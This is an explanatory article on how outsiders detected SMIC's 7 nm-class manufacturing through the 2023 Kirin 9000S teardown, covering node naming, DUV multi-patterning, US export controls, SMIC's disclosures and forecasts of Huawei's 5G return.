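# The 2023 Kirin 9000S Discovery and the Delay in Detecting Chinese Chipmaking Advances

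## Process nodes, lithography and the limits placed on Chinese chipmakers

The Kirin 9000S is the main processor of the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone that the Chinese company Huawei released in August 2023. In September, a laboratory that had taken the phone apart reported that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), mainland China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the chip on a 7-nanometre-class process. Many outside observers had thought that SMIC could not make such chips, or could make only tiny numbers of them, because the United States and its allies had spent years keeping the most advanced chipmaking tools out of China. The episode bears on how long a country can advance in chipmaking before outsiders confirm it, and on whether laboratory analysis of chips could check what a state declares about its own factories.

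SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Huawei designs its processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and pays a foundry to make them. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, builds transistors into its surface and adds layers of metal wiring on top. Each wafer yields hundreds of identical chips. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), has operated since 1987. TSMC (2019) put its capacity at the equivalent of more than 12 million 300 mm wafers a year.

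### What a node name means

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that until the mid-1990s this number matched both the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) and half the distance from one wire to the next, which were about the same size. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, so the same circuit fitted into roughly half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

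Chipmakers then began to shrink gates faster than wires. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. When Intel reached 22 nm in 2011, its gates were 26 nm long and its wire half-pitch was 40 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran, told Moore that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning". Most of the important features of a 7 nm transistor are considerably larger than 7 nm.

Engineers who want to describe a process therefore give its pitches. A pitch is the distance from one repeated feature to the next. In transistors of this generation the current runs through fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. Gates cross the fins at right angles, and metal wires above them connect the transistors into circuits, so a process has a fin pitch, a gate pitch and a metal pitch. The gate pitch multiplied by the metal pitch gives a good estimate, according to Moore, of the smallest area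 that a transistor can occupy. The area of a memory cell is useful too. This is a group of six transistors that stores one bit, and designers repeat it in large regular arrays and pack it very tightly. WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, lists these figures for three processes that all carried the 7 nm name:

| Process | Fin pitch | Gate pitch (densest) | Metal pitch | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
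| TSMC N7 | 30 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | 0.027 µm² |
| Samsung 7LPP | 27 nm | 54 nm | 36 nm | 0.026 µm² |
| GlobalFoundries 7 nm (cancelled in 2018) | 30 nm | 56 nm | 40 nm | 0.0269 µm² |

Samsung and TSMC both label a process 7-nanometre, but multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch gives an area about 15 percent smaller for Samsung's. Analysts also commonly compare processes by transistor density, but the result depends on which standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic, they use in the calculation. For TSMC's N7 process, WikiChip calculates about 91 million transistors per square millimetre with the dense cells and about 65 million with the faster ones.

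### Lithography and multi-patterning

Lithography sets how small these pitches can be. A machine, the scanner, shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. Developing the resist leaves some parts of the wafer bare, and the factory etches the pattern into them. The finest lines that a single exposure can print follow from a formula that Lin (2015), in *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes*, uses to compare the available machines:

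W = k₁ × λ / NA

Here W is half the pitch, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The factor k₁ covers everything else, from the mask to the resist. Its theoretical minimum is 0.25, but Lin considered 0.28 the practical minimum.

The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. The formula gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, and so a pitch of 80 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light. Their NA is only 0.33 and their k₁ is harder to reduce, but Lin still arrived at a pitch of about 32 nm. TSMC later reached a pitch of 76 nm with a single DUV exposure, slightly finer than Lin's figure but still nearly twice the 40 nm metal pitch of its 7 nm process.

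Multi-patterning produces lines closer together than a scanner can print in one exposure. In the simplest version, the factory splits one layer between two masks. The scanner prints every second line at a pitch of 80 nm, the factory etches those lines and applies fresh resist, and the scanner prints the remaining lines between them. The combined pitch is 40 nm if the second set lands exactly midway between the lines of the first.

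A different method, self-aligned double patterning, gets its extra lines from a single exposure:

1. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges at a pitch it can manage, say 120 nm.
2. The factory deposits a thin film over everything, including the side walls of the ridges.
3. An etch that works straight downwards strips the film from all flat surfaces and leaves it on the side walls.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls, or spacers, now stand where each ridge was, and the pitch is 60 nm.

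If the factory treats the spacers as new ridges and repeats the last three steps, the pitch falls to 30 nm. This is self-aligned quadruple patterning, which TSMC used to reach a fin pitch of 30 nm. A starting pitch of 76 nm would fall to 38 nm and then to 19 nm, the figure chentfred gives in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* for quadruple patterning with a DUV machine. Resolution alone would therefore not have stopped a chipmaker with only DUV machines at 7 nm.

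One drawback is that the lines come out evenly spaced only if one ridge and one spacer together measure exactly half the starting pitch, which is 60 nm in the example. If a ridge is 2 nm too wide, the spacing between lines alternates between 62 and 58 nm. Rick Gottscho of the equipment maker Lam Research said in *7nm lithography choices*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from about 2016, that quadruple patterning creates three separate dimensions that all have to match.

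Spacers also form long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the factory has to use more masks to cut the lines or block parts of them. For one dense wiring layer, chentfred counts one mask for the original ridges and up to four more for cuts and blocks. According to Semiconductor Engineering, ASML, the Dutch company that builds the EUV machines, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with DUV, compared with 9 with EUV alone. ASML had a commercial interest in promoting EUV, but nobody in the industry seems to have disputed that the difference was large.

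Every additional mask has to line up with patterns already on the wafer. Lin assumed that a 7 nm process could tolerate an error of about 2 nm between layers from different machines. When several layers each need several exposures, some patterns align with one another only indirectly, through other patterns, which Lin said can double the error. Misaligned features break or short-circuit connections, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each lithography step independently ruined 1 percent of chips, 34 steps would leave 71 percent working and 9 steps would leave 91 percent. Real steps are not equally risky, and Lin warned that several DUV exposures do not necessarily cause more defects than one EUV exposure, because the two technologies produce defects in different ways.

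Making 7 nm chips with DUV alone was expensive but affordable. Lin estimated that lithography for a 7 nm chip would cost 1.5 to 2.1 times as much as for a 10 nm chip. Using EUV for some layers lowered those estimates only slightly, even with a 250-watt light source, which ASML had yet to demonstrate at the time of the Semiconductor Engineering article. With a weaker source, using EUV would cost more than using DUV alone.

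TSMC first made 7 nm chips with DUV lithography. *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* (Shilov, 2018) reported that the company had begun volume production with 193 nm light and existing tools, which meant higher costs and longer production cycles. According to WikiChip, the process used quadruple patterning for the fins, double patterning for the gates and the five tightest metal layers, and single exposures for the wiring above. TSMC's first process with EUV, N7+, used it for four layers and entered volume production a year later, in the second quarter of 2019. Lack of EUV therefore did not rule out 7 nm production. However, TSMC could buy any other tool it wanted and call on the suppliers' engineers to keep it running. It was much harder to judge from outside whether SMIC could do the same without that freedom and at a worthwhile yield.

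### The restrictions up to October 2022

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 for a reported $120 million, but the United States pressed the Dutch government to withhold the export licence, and ASML never delivered it. No Chinese chipmaker has obtained an EUV machine from ASML since.

In 2019 the first Trump administration separately cut off Huawei's access to American technology. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says this seemed at the time to condemn the company to irreversible decline. Huawei could still design chips and have TSMC make them, but in May 2020 the US Commerce Department required foreign foundries to get a licence if they used American equipment to make Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September.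 This left SMIC as Huawei's obvious alternative.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to send it any goods or technology under American jurisdiction. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restates that an organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, set a presumption of denial for SMIC only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and promised to judge other applications case by case. Much chipmaking equipment is used for both older and newer nodes, so the wording left SMIC considerable room to keep buying.

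The bureau's rule of October 2022 went further and covered the whole country. According to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made logic chips with non-planar transistors, such as those with fins, at 16 nm or 14 nm or below. Two kinds of memory chip had separate thresholds. The bureau would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to support such production, even with goods that US export rules did not otherwise cover.

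SMIC had announced volume production at 14 nm in November 2019, so it had already reached the threshold. The threshold rested partly on a node name, which is an imprecise measure, although the reference to non-planar transistors tied it to a physical feature. Much of the rule applied only to factories above the threshold, so suppliers had to find out what a factory made. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the bureau explained that each building counts separately. If a company ran a 14 nm line in one building and a 28 nm line next door, only the first building would come under the control. To tell such buildings apart, the bureau advised Americans to consult public information, market data, the capabilities of the equipment in question and the customer's own statements about its use.

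None of those is direct evidence of what a production line makes, and the export controls may have made better evidence harder to get. CSIS reports that American and allied equipment makers have lost much of their business in China and so are less able to follow its chip industry. The most capable DUV scanners come from the Netherlands, and the Dutch government did not require export licenses for them until September 2023.

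### Capability, yield, capacity and detection lag

Much of the later argument about SMIC depended on three quantities that are easy to confuse. Process capability is the most advanced node on which a chipmaker can manufacture. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Capacity is the number of wafers a factory can process in a month on a given node. One working chip proves capability but is almost no evidence of yield or capacity.

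A hypothetical factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm in diameter with room for about 600 chips of 100 square millimetres. It would make 3 million good chips a month at a yield of 50 percent and 600,000 at a yield of 10 percent, but good chips from the two cases could look the same under a microscope. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for the chip-analysis firm TechInsights after it had examined an earlier SMIC chip, Abt said that SMIC had shown it could fabricate 7 nm features, but expected its production capability to be "very limited". The finding about 7 nm features came from measurement, while Abt inferred the limit on production from how hard the work is without EUV.

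Detection lag is the time from a stated starting event to public confirmation by outsiders. The word "public" matters because an intelligence service may know earlier and keep quiet. The choice of starting event matters more because a process has no single start date. A foundry first decides how to pattern each layer. Greg McIntyre of the Belgian research centre IMEC told Semiconductor Engineering that this happens roughly two years before risk production, the early manufacturing that precedes full qualification. Volume production follows, and then products go on sale. TSMC planned risk production of N6, a successor to its first 7 nm processes, for the first quarter of 2020 and volume production by the end of that year. It began volume production of N7+ in the second quarter of 2019 and announced in October that customers' products were reaching the market in high volume.

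If a process followed intervals like these and a laboratory identified it one month after the first phone went on sale, the detection lag would be one month from first sale, about six months from volume production, about fifteen months from risk production and more than three years from the decision on how to build it. The lag from first sale is the most useful for judging how quickly laboratories work, but a government trying to learn of a new capability before it yields chips in quantity would have to count from risk production or earlier. Only the date of sale is reliably public, because the earlier dates usually come from the chipmaker, and a company under sanctions has good reason not to publish them.

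## What was publicly known before the phone, 2020 to August 2023

SMIC did publish some of those dates, at least until early 2021. It called the successor to its 14 nm process N+1 and the process after that N+2, names that don't specify a size in nanometres. Both processes make FinFETs, which are transistors with fins. In formal documents, SMIC referred only to its first generation of FinFET, meaning 14 nm, and its second, which the trade press took to mean N+1.

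### SMIC's statements on N+1

In the release for its February 2020 results call, SMIC (2020) said little more than that it expected customer engagement on the second generation to continue. On a results call early that year, a participant asked how N+1 compared with the 7 nm processes of Samsung and TSMC. CDRinfo's *China's SMIC Says Its N-1 Production Process Could Partially Compete With 7nm* (2020), which misnames the process in its title, reports the answer from SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, who had once directed research and development at TSMC. Liang said that N+1 improved performance by 20 percent over SMIC's own 14 nm process, cut power consumption by 57 percent, and shrank logic circuits by 63 percent and a complete chip by 55 percent. On power and scaling, he said, "you can call it very close to 7", but he thought that the market's 7 nm processes offered a larger performance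 gain, of about 35 percent.

Shrinking logic circuits by 63 percent let N+1 fit about 2.7 times as many logic transistors into the same space. By the old rule that each generation halves the area, one generation beyond 14 nm would give a factor of 2, and two would give a factor of 4. N+1 fell between them, which may be why journalists variously described it as 7, 8 or 10 nm. A complete chip shrank less than its logic did, presumably because the memory and other circuits shrank less. If both performance figures start from the same baseline, an N+1 chip would run about 11 percent slower than one made on a typical 7 nm process (1.20 / 1.35 ≈ 0.89).

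Reports conflicted on other details. According to CDRinfo's transcription, Liang said that N+1 could reduce the mask count by "around 10" compared with a normal 7 nm process. Shilov (2020), in *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, instead quoted a spokesperson who promised costs about 10 percent lower. The mask claim would be more revealing, because using ten fewer masks would mean that SMIC had avoided some of the multi-patterning that 7 nm normally needs with DUV.

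The two accounts also disagree about N+2. CDRinfo reported that neither process would need EUV and that SMIC would move a few N+2 layers to EUV once it had a machine. Shilov reported that N+2 would use EUV. Readers of Shilov's version had good reason to think SMIC would not get past N+1, because the United States had blocked delivery of the machine. Shilov's schedule was about right. SMIC planned risk production of N+1 for the fourth quarter of 2020, and Shilov expected high-volume production in 2021 or 2022.

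### The Innosilicon tape-out

In October 2020, Innosilicon, a chip-design company in Zhuhai, announced the first successful tape-out on SMIC's N+1 process (Innosilicon, 2020). A tape-out is the handover of a finished design to the foundry, but Innosilicon evidently had chips already, because it said they had passed all their function tests. It had spent tens of millions of yuan since 2019 adapting its design to a process that was not yet mature. Several months of test rounds had also helped SMIC overcome a "bottleneck in the production yield". Innosilicon was advertising its own work, but it is unlikely to have invented a yield problem at its supplier.

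Chips that work in a laboratory are still a long way from a product. CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020) explained that a successful tape-out means devices meet their performance targets in the lab, while mass production also depends on reliability. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 '7 nm' Chip*, Shilov wrote that Innosilicon had not disclosed whether the N+1 chip was commercial or only a test chip. Even a commercial chip might need another year to reach mass production.

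The bigger doubt in October 2020 was whether SMIC could make FinFET chips at all under American restrictions. Szeho Ng, an analyst at China Renaissance Securities whom Shilov quoted, estimated that SMIC had enough spare parts and materials for three to six months. In Ng's base case, SMIC's FinFET business would "largely halt" and the company would refit those lines for 28 nm and older nodes. This was reasonable because American companies made most of the machines for etching, deposition and measurement, and replacing one with another supplier's machine meant adjusting the whole production flow. SMIC could still buy DUV scanners from ASML.

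Shilov thought N+1 and N+2 might become fairly popular if SMIC had stockpiled enough tools and parts, because some analysts believed both processes used nearly the same equipment as 14 nm. The two forecasts differed in their assumptions about American licensing policy and SMIC's stockpiles. The December listing was milder than Ng had assumed, and SMIC's FinFET lines kept running.

### Liang's letter and the annual report

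On 5 December, Gizmochina's *SMIC commences small scale trial production of its second-gen N+1 process* (2020) dated the start of trial production to roughly when SMIC had planned it. Ten days later, a dispute on SMIC's board brought out another date. The company had appointed Chiang Shang-yi, a former TSMC executive and reportedly Liang's old boss there, as vice chairman. According to CnTechPost's *SMIC co-CEO offers to resign as company hires former TSMC exec* (2020), Liang told the board that he had not known about the appointment beforehand and offered to resign. Clarke's *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign* quotes Liang as writing that he felt "no longer respected and trusted".

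A resignation letter in Liang's name spread online. According to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, Liang wrote that SMIC had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm during his time there and that risk production of the 7 nm process would begin in April 2021. He called the process "7 nm", a name SMIC had avoided.

The letter is hard to weigh as evidence. In Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020), Bloomberg reported that SMIC's shares had fallen almost 10 percent and that the company was still trying to reach Liang, so it did not at first vouch for the letter. If the letter was genuine, its author had been largely responsible for SMIC's advanced processes and knew the schedule as well as anybody, but he was also in a dispute about his own standing and had good reason to stress his achievements. Liang stayed,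 and Caixin Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) says that SMIC persuaded him with extra perks. The article, from July 2021, also says that SMIC was investing in mass production of 7 nm chips, although it had cut its research staff by 8 percent since 2019.

By then, SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) had provided much stronger public evidence. In a letter dated 31 March 2021, the company's chairman, Zhou Zixue, wrote to shareholders that second-generation FinFET had "entered into risk production". SMIC's directors warranted that the annual report was accurate and accepted legal responsibility for it, which nobody had done for Liang's letter or Innosilicon's press release. Zhou did not say when risk production had started. The original plan was late 2020 and Liang's letter gave April 2021, so SMIC may have met the original plan or started slightly ahead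 of Liang's later date. Liang's "7 nm" and Zhou's "second generation" may also not have been exactly the same process. An outsider could not have settled this from public documents, but could have known by the end of March 2021 that SMIC had begun early manufacturing of something more advanced than 14 nm.

The same annual report gave almost no help with the questions of how advanced the process was or how many wafers SMIC was making on it:

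- The finest node that SMIC defined was 14 nm. Each node in its definitions covered everything down to the next finer one on the list, and nothing came after 14 nm, so N+1 wafers could apparently count as "14 nanometer".
- SMIC's chart of wafer sales combined 14 nm with 28 nm. Any revenue from N+1 would have disappeared into a category that also contained a much older process.
- Zhou put installed FinFET capacity at 15,000 wafers, presumably per month, without dividing it between generations. Under the report's general rule, wafer quantities are in 8-inch equivalents and one 12-inch (300 mm) wafer counts as 2.25. If Zhou followed that rule, SMIC had capacity for only about 6,700 of the larger wafers.

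### The MinerVa chip

The first physical proof that SMIC was making 7nm chips came from a Bitcoin miner, a machine that repeats one cryptographic calculation to try to earn new bitcoins. It was sold by MinerVa Semiconductor, a little-known company that Asia Times (2023) describes as a Henan-based supplier first registered in Canada and later in Hong Kong. *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, published by the research newsletter SemiAnalysis on 20 July 2022, sets out the chronology (an ASIC is a chip designed for one task). By MinerVa's account, its chip had been in production since July 2021. The company added product information and a picture to its website on 22 September 2021. TechInsights later bought the chip on the open market and sent it to its laboratories.

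If MinerVa's July 2021 date is right, SMIC had been making the chip for a year before outsiders identified the process, and the product had been on a public website for ten of those months. The delay was nearly sixteen months if counted from Zhou's letter. MinerVa, the customer, is the only source for the July 2021 date. The web page is stronger evidence, but it shows only that MinerVa was promoting the product by September, not that it had delivered any.

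TechInsights wrote cautiously in its first announcement, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" and that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with scaled logic and memory cells. The caution about memory was important because a phone processor needs large blocks of densely packed memory next to its logic. A mining chip consists mostly of copies of one calculating circuit and has very little memory, so a foundry could make it without having a dense memory cell that works reliably millions of times over on a single chip.

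The chip was also tiny, at 19.3 square millimetres, and small chips are much easier to make. Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per unit of area. The share of chips of area A that escape them all is then

Y = e^(−D × A)

A process could be good enough for MinerVa's mining chips and still produce far too few working phone chips for Huawei. If 80 percent of 19.3 mm² chips work, then on the same wafer only about 29 percent (0.8 to the power of 107/19.3) of 107 mm² chips would work, the size TechInsights later measured for the Kirin 9000S. Mining chips also tolerate defects better, because they can be designed to keep working when a few of their identical circuits fail.

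SemiAnalysis counted 120 chips on each of the miner's three boards, or 360 per machine. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 3,500 chips of this size, so even at a yield of only 10 percent, one wafer would supply about 350 working chips, almost enough for one miner. The miner's presence on the open market was therefore good evidence that SMIC had a paying customer, but weak evidence that it was making the chips in volume.

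TechInsights then compared the chip with TSMC's 7 nm technology. *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* dropped the firm's earlier qualifier "appears" and reported many similarities between the two companies' processes. TechInsights had earlier made a stronger claim, that the first images suggested a "close copy". SMIC had hired engineers from TSMC, including Liang, which may explain some of the resemblance. SemiAnalysis credited SMIC's progress partly to these hires, along with state subsidies and the company's own expertise. Engineers who have to reach similar dimensions with similar DUV scanners may also arrive at similar solutions without copying.

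The second title is overstated, though. SMIC lacked the most advanced Western equipment but had plenty of other Western equipment, and Abt said on TechInsights' own question-and-answer page that the analysis could not identify which tools had made the chip.

Abt had inferred very limited production from the difficulty of working without EUV. SemiAnalysis instead expected SMIC to reach very large volumes over time, because almost all the equipment for its 14 nm process would also work for 7 nm. It suggested that SMIC could scale the process up for high-end consumer chips. Neither had direct evidence of yield or capacity, but SemiAnalysis was closer to right about what SMIC would make next.

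SemiAnalysis mistakenly called the process N+2, which caused confusion later. TechInsights used the name N+1 in the title of its detailed comparison with other 7 nm processes, and N+1 is now the usual identification. Asia Times reported Liang as saying that N+1 was suitable only for low-power chips, while N+2 could make more powerful ones at a higher cost. Anyone who believed that N+2 had been in a Bitcoin miner since 2021 would therefore have missed SMIC's progress between the miner and the Mate 60 Pro.

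The discovery surprised people who followed the industry for a living. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst who writes TechInsights' *Chip Insider* newsletter, recalled that SMIC had been working on 7 nm in 2018 and 2019, announced it in early 2020 and scheduled risk production for the end of that year. Hutcheson (2022) wrote in *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, "However so many, including myself, didn't believe it was commercially feasible." He thought the real news was that the process existed.

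Hutcheson's admission shows that he knew SMIC's timetable and discounted it, so a lack of information was not the problem. He doubted that the process was commercially feasible, and the MinerVa chip did not strictly refute this, since nobody outside the company knew what SMIC charged or how many chips it threw away. Many of the sceptics probably erred by judging SMIC by the standards of a normal commercial foundry, because a state that wants its foundry to succeed may not care whether the process makes money.

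### What SMIC stopped disclosing

SMIC began omitting revenue by node from its results shortly before the MinerVa discovery. Its 2021 annual results, published on 30 March 2022, still broke down wafer revenue by technology node (Global Times, 2022). The first-quarter results it published six weeks later split wafer revenue by application and wafer size, with no figures for any node (SMIC, 2022).

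According to Gizchina's *Global smartphone sales will drop by at least 200 million units* (2022), Zhao Haijun, the other co-chief executive, said that SMIC did not build its factories around single nodes. One factory might make 55, 40, 28 and 22 nm chips, he said, so statistics by node were difficult to compile and of little practical use. This may be partly right, since node names are loose and investors might care more about which markets a foundry serves. But SMIC had managed to compile the statistics for the previous year's results. It had also already merged 14 nm with 28 nm, so the table would not have revealed N+1, and the change hid little more about SMIC's advanced processes.

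The next change is easier to connect with sanctions. On 11 August 2022, three weeks after the MinerVa news, SMIC still described its range as running from 0.35 micron to 14 nm. In its next quarterly results, on 10 November, this became "0.35 micron to FinFET". The United States had introduced a rule on FinFET production in October, and SMIC said in the November document that the rule would adversely affect its production. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the rule mattered more to the change than the embarrassment of the teardown. SMIC (2023) kept the new wording in its interim report, which ends the list of nodes with "28 nanometer and FinFET". FinFET is a type of transistor, so the word could cover 14 nm, N+1, N+2 or anything later.

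In May 2023 SMIC also removed 14 nm from the list of services on its website, but not from every page. Shilov found in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* that the page about shuttle services, which put several customers' designs on one wafer, still offered 14 nm "on a regular basis". Another page gave 14 nm as the lower end of SMIC's range.

Observers disagreed about why SMIC had removed 14 nm. Shilov thought it reasonable for SMIC to withdraw the process if it could no longer get the necessary tools and spare parts. The DigiTimes journalists Liang and Ke, in *Why are Huawei, SMIC taking different approaches against US curbs?*, suspected that SMIC had taken its FinFET work "underground" before new Dutch and Japanese restrictions arrived. They noted that Zhao had talked freely on the latest earnings call about expansion at older nodes but had said nothing about production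 at 14 nm or development beyond it. A month later, Liang and Lu (2023), in *SMIC subsidiary continues to fulfill Chinese demands for FinFET capabilities*, cited Chinese media reports that SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary, Semiconductor Manufacturing South China, was still offering 14 nm and below. Liang and Ke were right. Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale in August, and a chip takes months to get from the factory into a phone, so SMIC was probably making the Kirin 9000S at about the time it took 14 nm off the list.

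### Forecasts of a Huawei 5G phone

Speculation that Huawei would return to 5G phones was common for almost a year before it did. Its stock of 5G chips from TSMC had run out in the third quarter of 2022, according to Asia Times, and its recent phones used the older 4G standard.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2022 that Huawei could be selling 5G phones again as early as 2023. According to *Huawei reportedly looking to work around US sanctions with redesigned 5G phones* (Wooden, 2022), the newspaper said the company would redesign its phones around chips that sanctions did not cover. Total Telecom's *Huawei needs to bring 5G phones back to the market* adds that Huawei would replace the Kirin with less advanced Chinese chips in reworked versions of existing models, which would probably make the phones worse. This reporting came three months after the MinerVa discovery, but its sources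 evidently did not expect SMIC's 7 nm process to make new Kirin chips possible.

On 2 June 2023 the market-research firm Counterpoint wrote that HiSilicon would relaunch the Kirin with 5G support on SMIC's N+1 process. According to Asia Times, Counterpoint expected a yield below 50 percent to limit Huawei to between 2 and 4 million 5G chips that year, which would go into mid-range phones such as the Nova and Enjoy series rather than the flagship Mate and P series. Counterpoint later deleted its "forward-looking comments and opinions", saying it wanted to avoid misunderstanding. On 14 June someone, apparently Huawei, denied an accurate rumour that the coming Mate 60 would support 5G.

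Reuters spread the idea much more widely on 12 July. In its story, which The Hindu (2023) published, three unnamed research firms said Huawei should be able to get 5G chips from SMIC and return to the 5G phone market by the end of the year. They cited industry sources, including Huawei's suppliers. One firm expected SMIC to use its N+1 process with a yield below 50 percent, and forecast shipments of 2 to 4 million phones. Another estimated up to 10 million phones without explaining its figure, and had noticed that Huawei had asked SMIC for 5G components below 14 nm. The firms thought Huawei could produce 5G versions of flagship models such as the P60 in 2023 and would probably launch new ones in early 2024.

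The forecast of 2 to 4 million matches Counterpoint's in every particular, so it may well have come from Counterpoint. Readers who took the two reports as independent confirmation of a low yield were perhaps counting one estimate twice. Later that month Nikkei reported that Huawei would restart production of 5G chips in 2023, with phones to follow in 2024. Compared with what Huawei released in August, the forecasts come out as follows:

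| Forecast | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times*, October 2022 | 5G phones in 2023, with Chinese-made chips | A less advanced chip in place of the Kirin; reworked old models |
| Counterpoint, June 2023 | A 5G Kirin made by SMIC in 2023 | N+1 (it was N+2); mid-range phones only |
| Research firms quoted by Reuters, July 2023 | 5G chips from SMIC; flagship phones by the end of the year | N+1; new models only in early 2024 |
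| Nikkei, July 2023 | 5G chip production in 2023 | No phones until 2024 |

The shipment forecasts are harder to check because the number of phones Huawei went on to sell was later disputed. Mo (2023), in *Is Huawei preparing a return to 5G smartphones?*, quoted another unnamed analyst who expected shipments of 8 to 10 million phones at first, if all went well, over an unspecified period. Doug Fuller, who studies the chip industry at Copenhagen Business School, told Reuters that Huawei could absorb the cost of a poor yield if it wanted to, but that he did not expect the chips to be competitive on price.

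To forecast only 4 million phones a year, a forecaster has to assume a yield far below 50 percent, or that most of SMIC's FinFET capacity was going to other products. None of the published forecasts explained which. At about 600 chips per wafer and a yield of 50 percent, Huawei would need about 13,300 wafers for 4 million phones. SMIC could produce that many in two months, even on the lower reading of the FinFET capacity it had reported for 2020, about 6,700 large wafers a month.

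Asia Times explained how it reached its production estimate. It cited unnamed "IT writers" for a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month at near-7 nm, assumed 300 chips per wafer, and calculated an annual output of 10.8 million chips at a 30 percent yield or 18 million at 50 percent. The Kirin 9000S was later found to be small enough to fit about twice as many chips on a wafer, which would roughly double both estimates. The yields were also guesses. A Chinese research note from March 2023 put SMIC's yield at 65 percent for 14 nm and 30 percent for 7 nm, while SMIC's subsidiary claimed 95 percent for 14 nm and had never published a figure for any smaller node.

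By the summer of 2023, informed observers doubted that a SMIC-made 5G chip would make business sense, but few thought it impossible. Donnie Teng of Nomura Securities, who put the yield at about 50 percent, told Nikkei that "the chip being available and the chip being commercially ready are different things". In a TechNode (2023) column published about two weeks before the phone went on sale, the consultant Stewart Randall expected low yields and limited capacity, and thought the chip might not be commercially viable until both improved.

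Hardly anyone suggested publicly that SMIC might have moved on from N+1. One exception was Shilov, who wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* that the company might have developed a new process for Huawei. He reasoned that SMIC had designed N+1 for inexpensive chips and that a large phone processor would be difficult to make on it.

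## How the Kirin 9000S was identified, August to October 2023

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale in China on 29 August 2023 without announcing it first. The advertised specifications included satellite calls but no information about the chipset's power (Reuters, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*, The Express Tribune, 2023). Buyers soon posted teardown videos, along with speed tests that suggested the phone could download data faster than leading 5G phones.

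A video could not show who had made the processor. On 3 September, Shilov collected the rumours for Tom's Hardware in *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*. Screenshots showed the chip's clock speeds. One rumour, attributed to TechInsights, was that SMIC had made the chip with its second 7 nm process. The state-controlled newspaper Global Times claimed that the chip used a 5 nm-class process and some form of stacking. Shilov thought both node names probably referred to SMIC's N+2 process, which Chinese analysts had called 5 nm about a year earlier.

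The phone reached TechInsights' Ottawa laboratory less than a week after going on sale, according to Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back*. TechInsights posted a notice that it had begun checking whether the processor was "indeed" N+2. Bloomberg News had commissioned the teardown, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions* (2023). The processor was removed from the phone on 3 September, according to the caption of a Bloomberg photograph in *Tech war* (2023), a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star. On 4 September, Bloomberg published the finding that SMIC had made the chip using N+2. TechInsights said it had done the analysis in 24 hours.

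The detection lag was therefore six days from the phone's first sale. TechInsights' reports date the launch to 3 September, when Huawei opened general sales, which makes the lag one day.

### From the phone to the bare die

In the Mate 60 Pro, a package of memory chips sits on top of the processor's package, and solder balls connect the two. The rumour about stacking may have referred only to this arrangement. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* lists the component as 14.52 by 14.20 mm and 0.58 mm thick.

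The printing on the package, which here included the code Hi36A0 GFCV120, is the quickest thing to check, but it is weak evidence because whoever packages a chip can print anything on it. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*, Huawei phones released in 2020 and 2021 had similar markings on their Kirin 9000 processors, which TSMC had made. Anyone relying on the printing alone could easily have mistaken the new chip for an old one.

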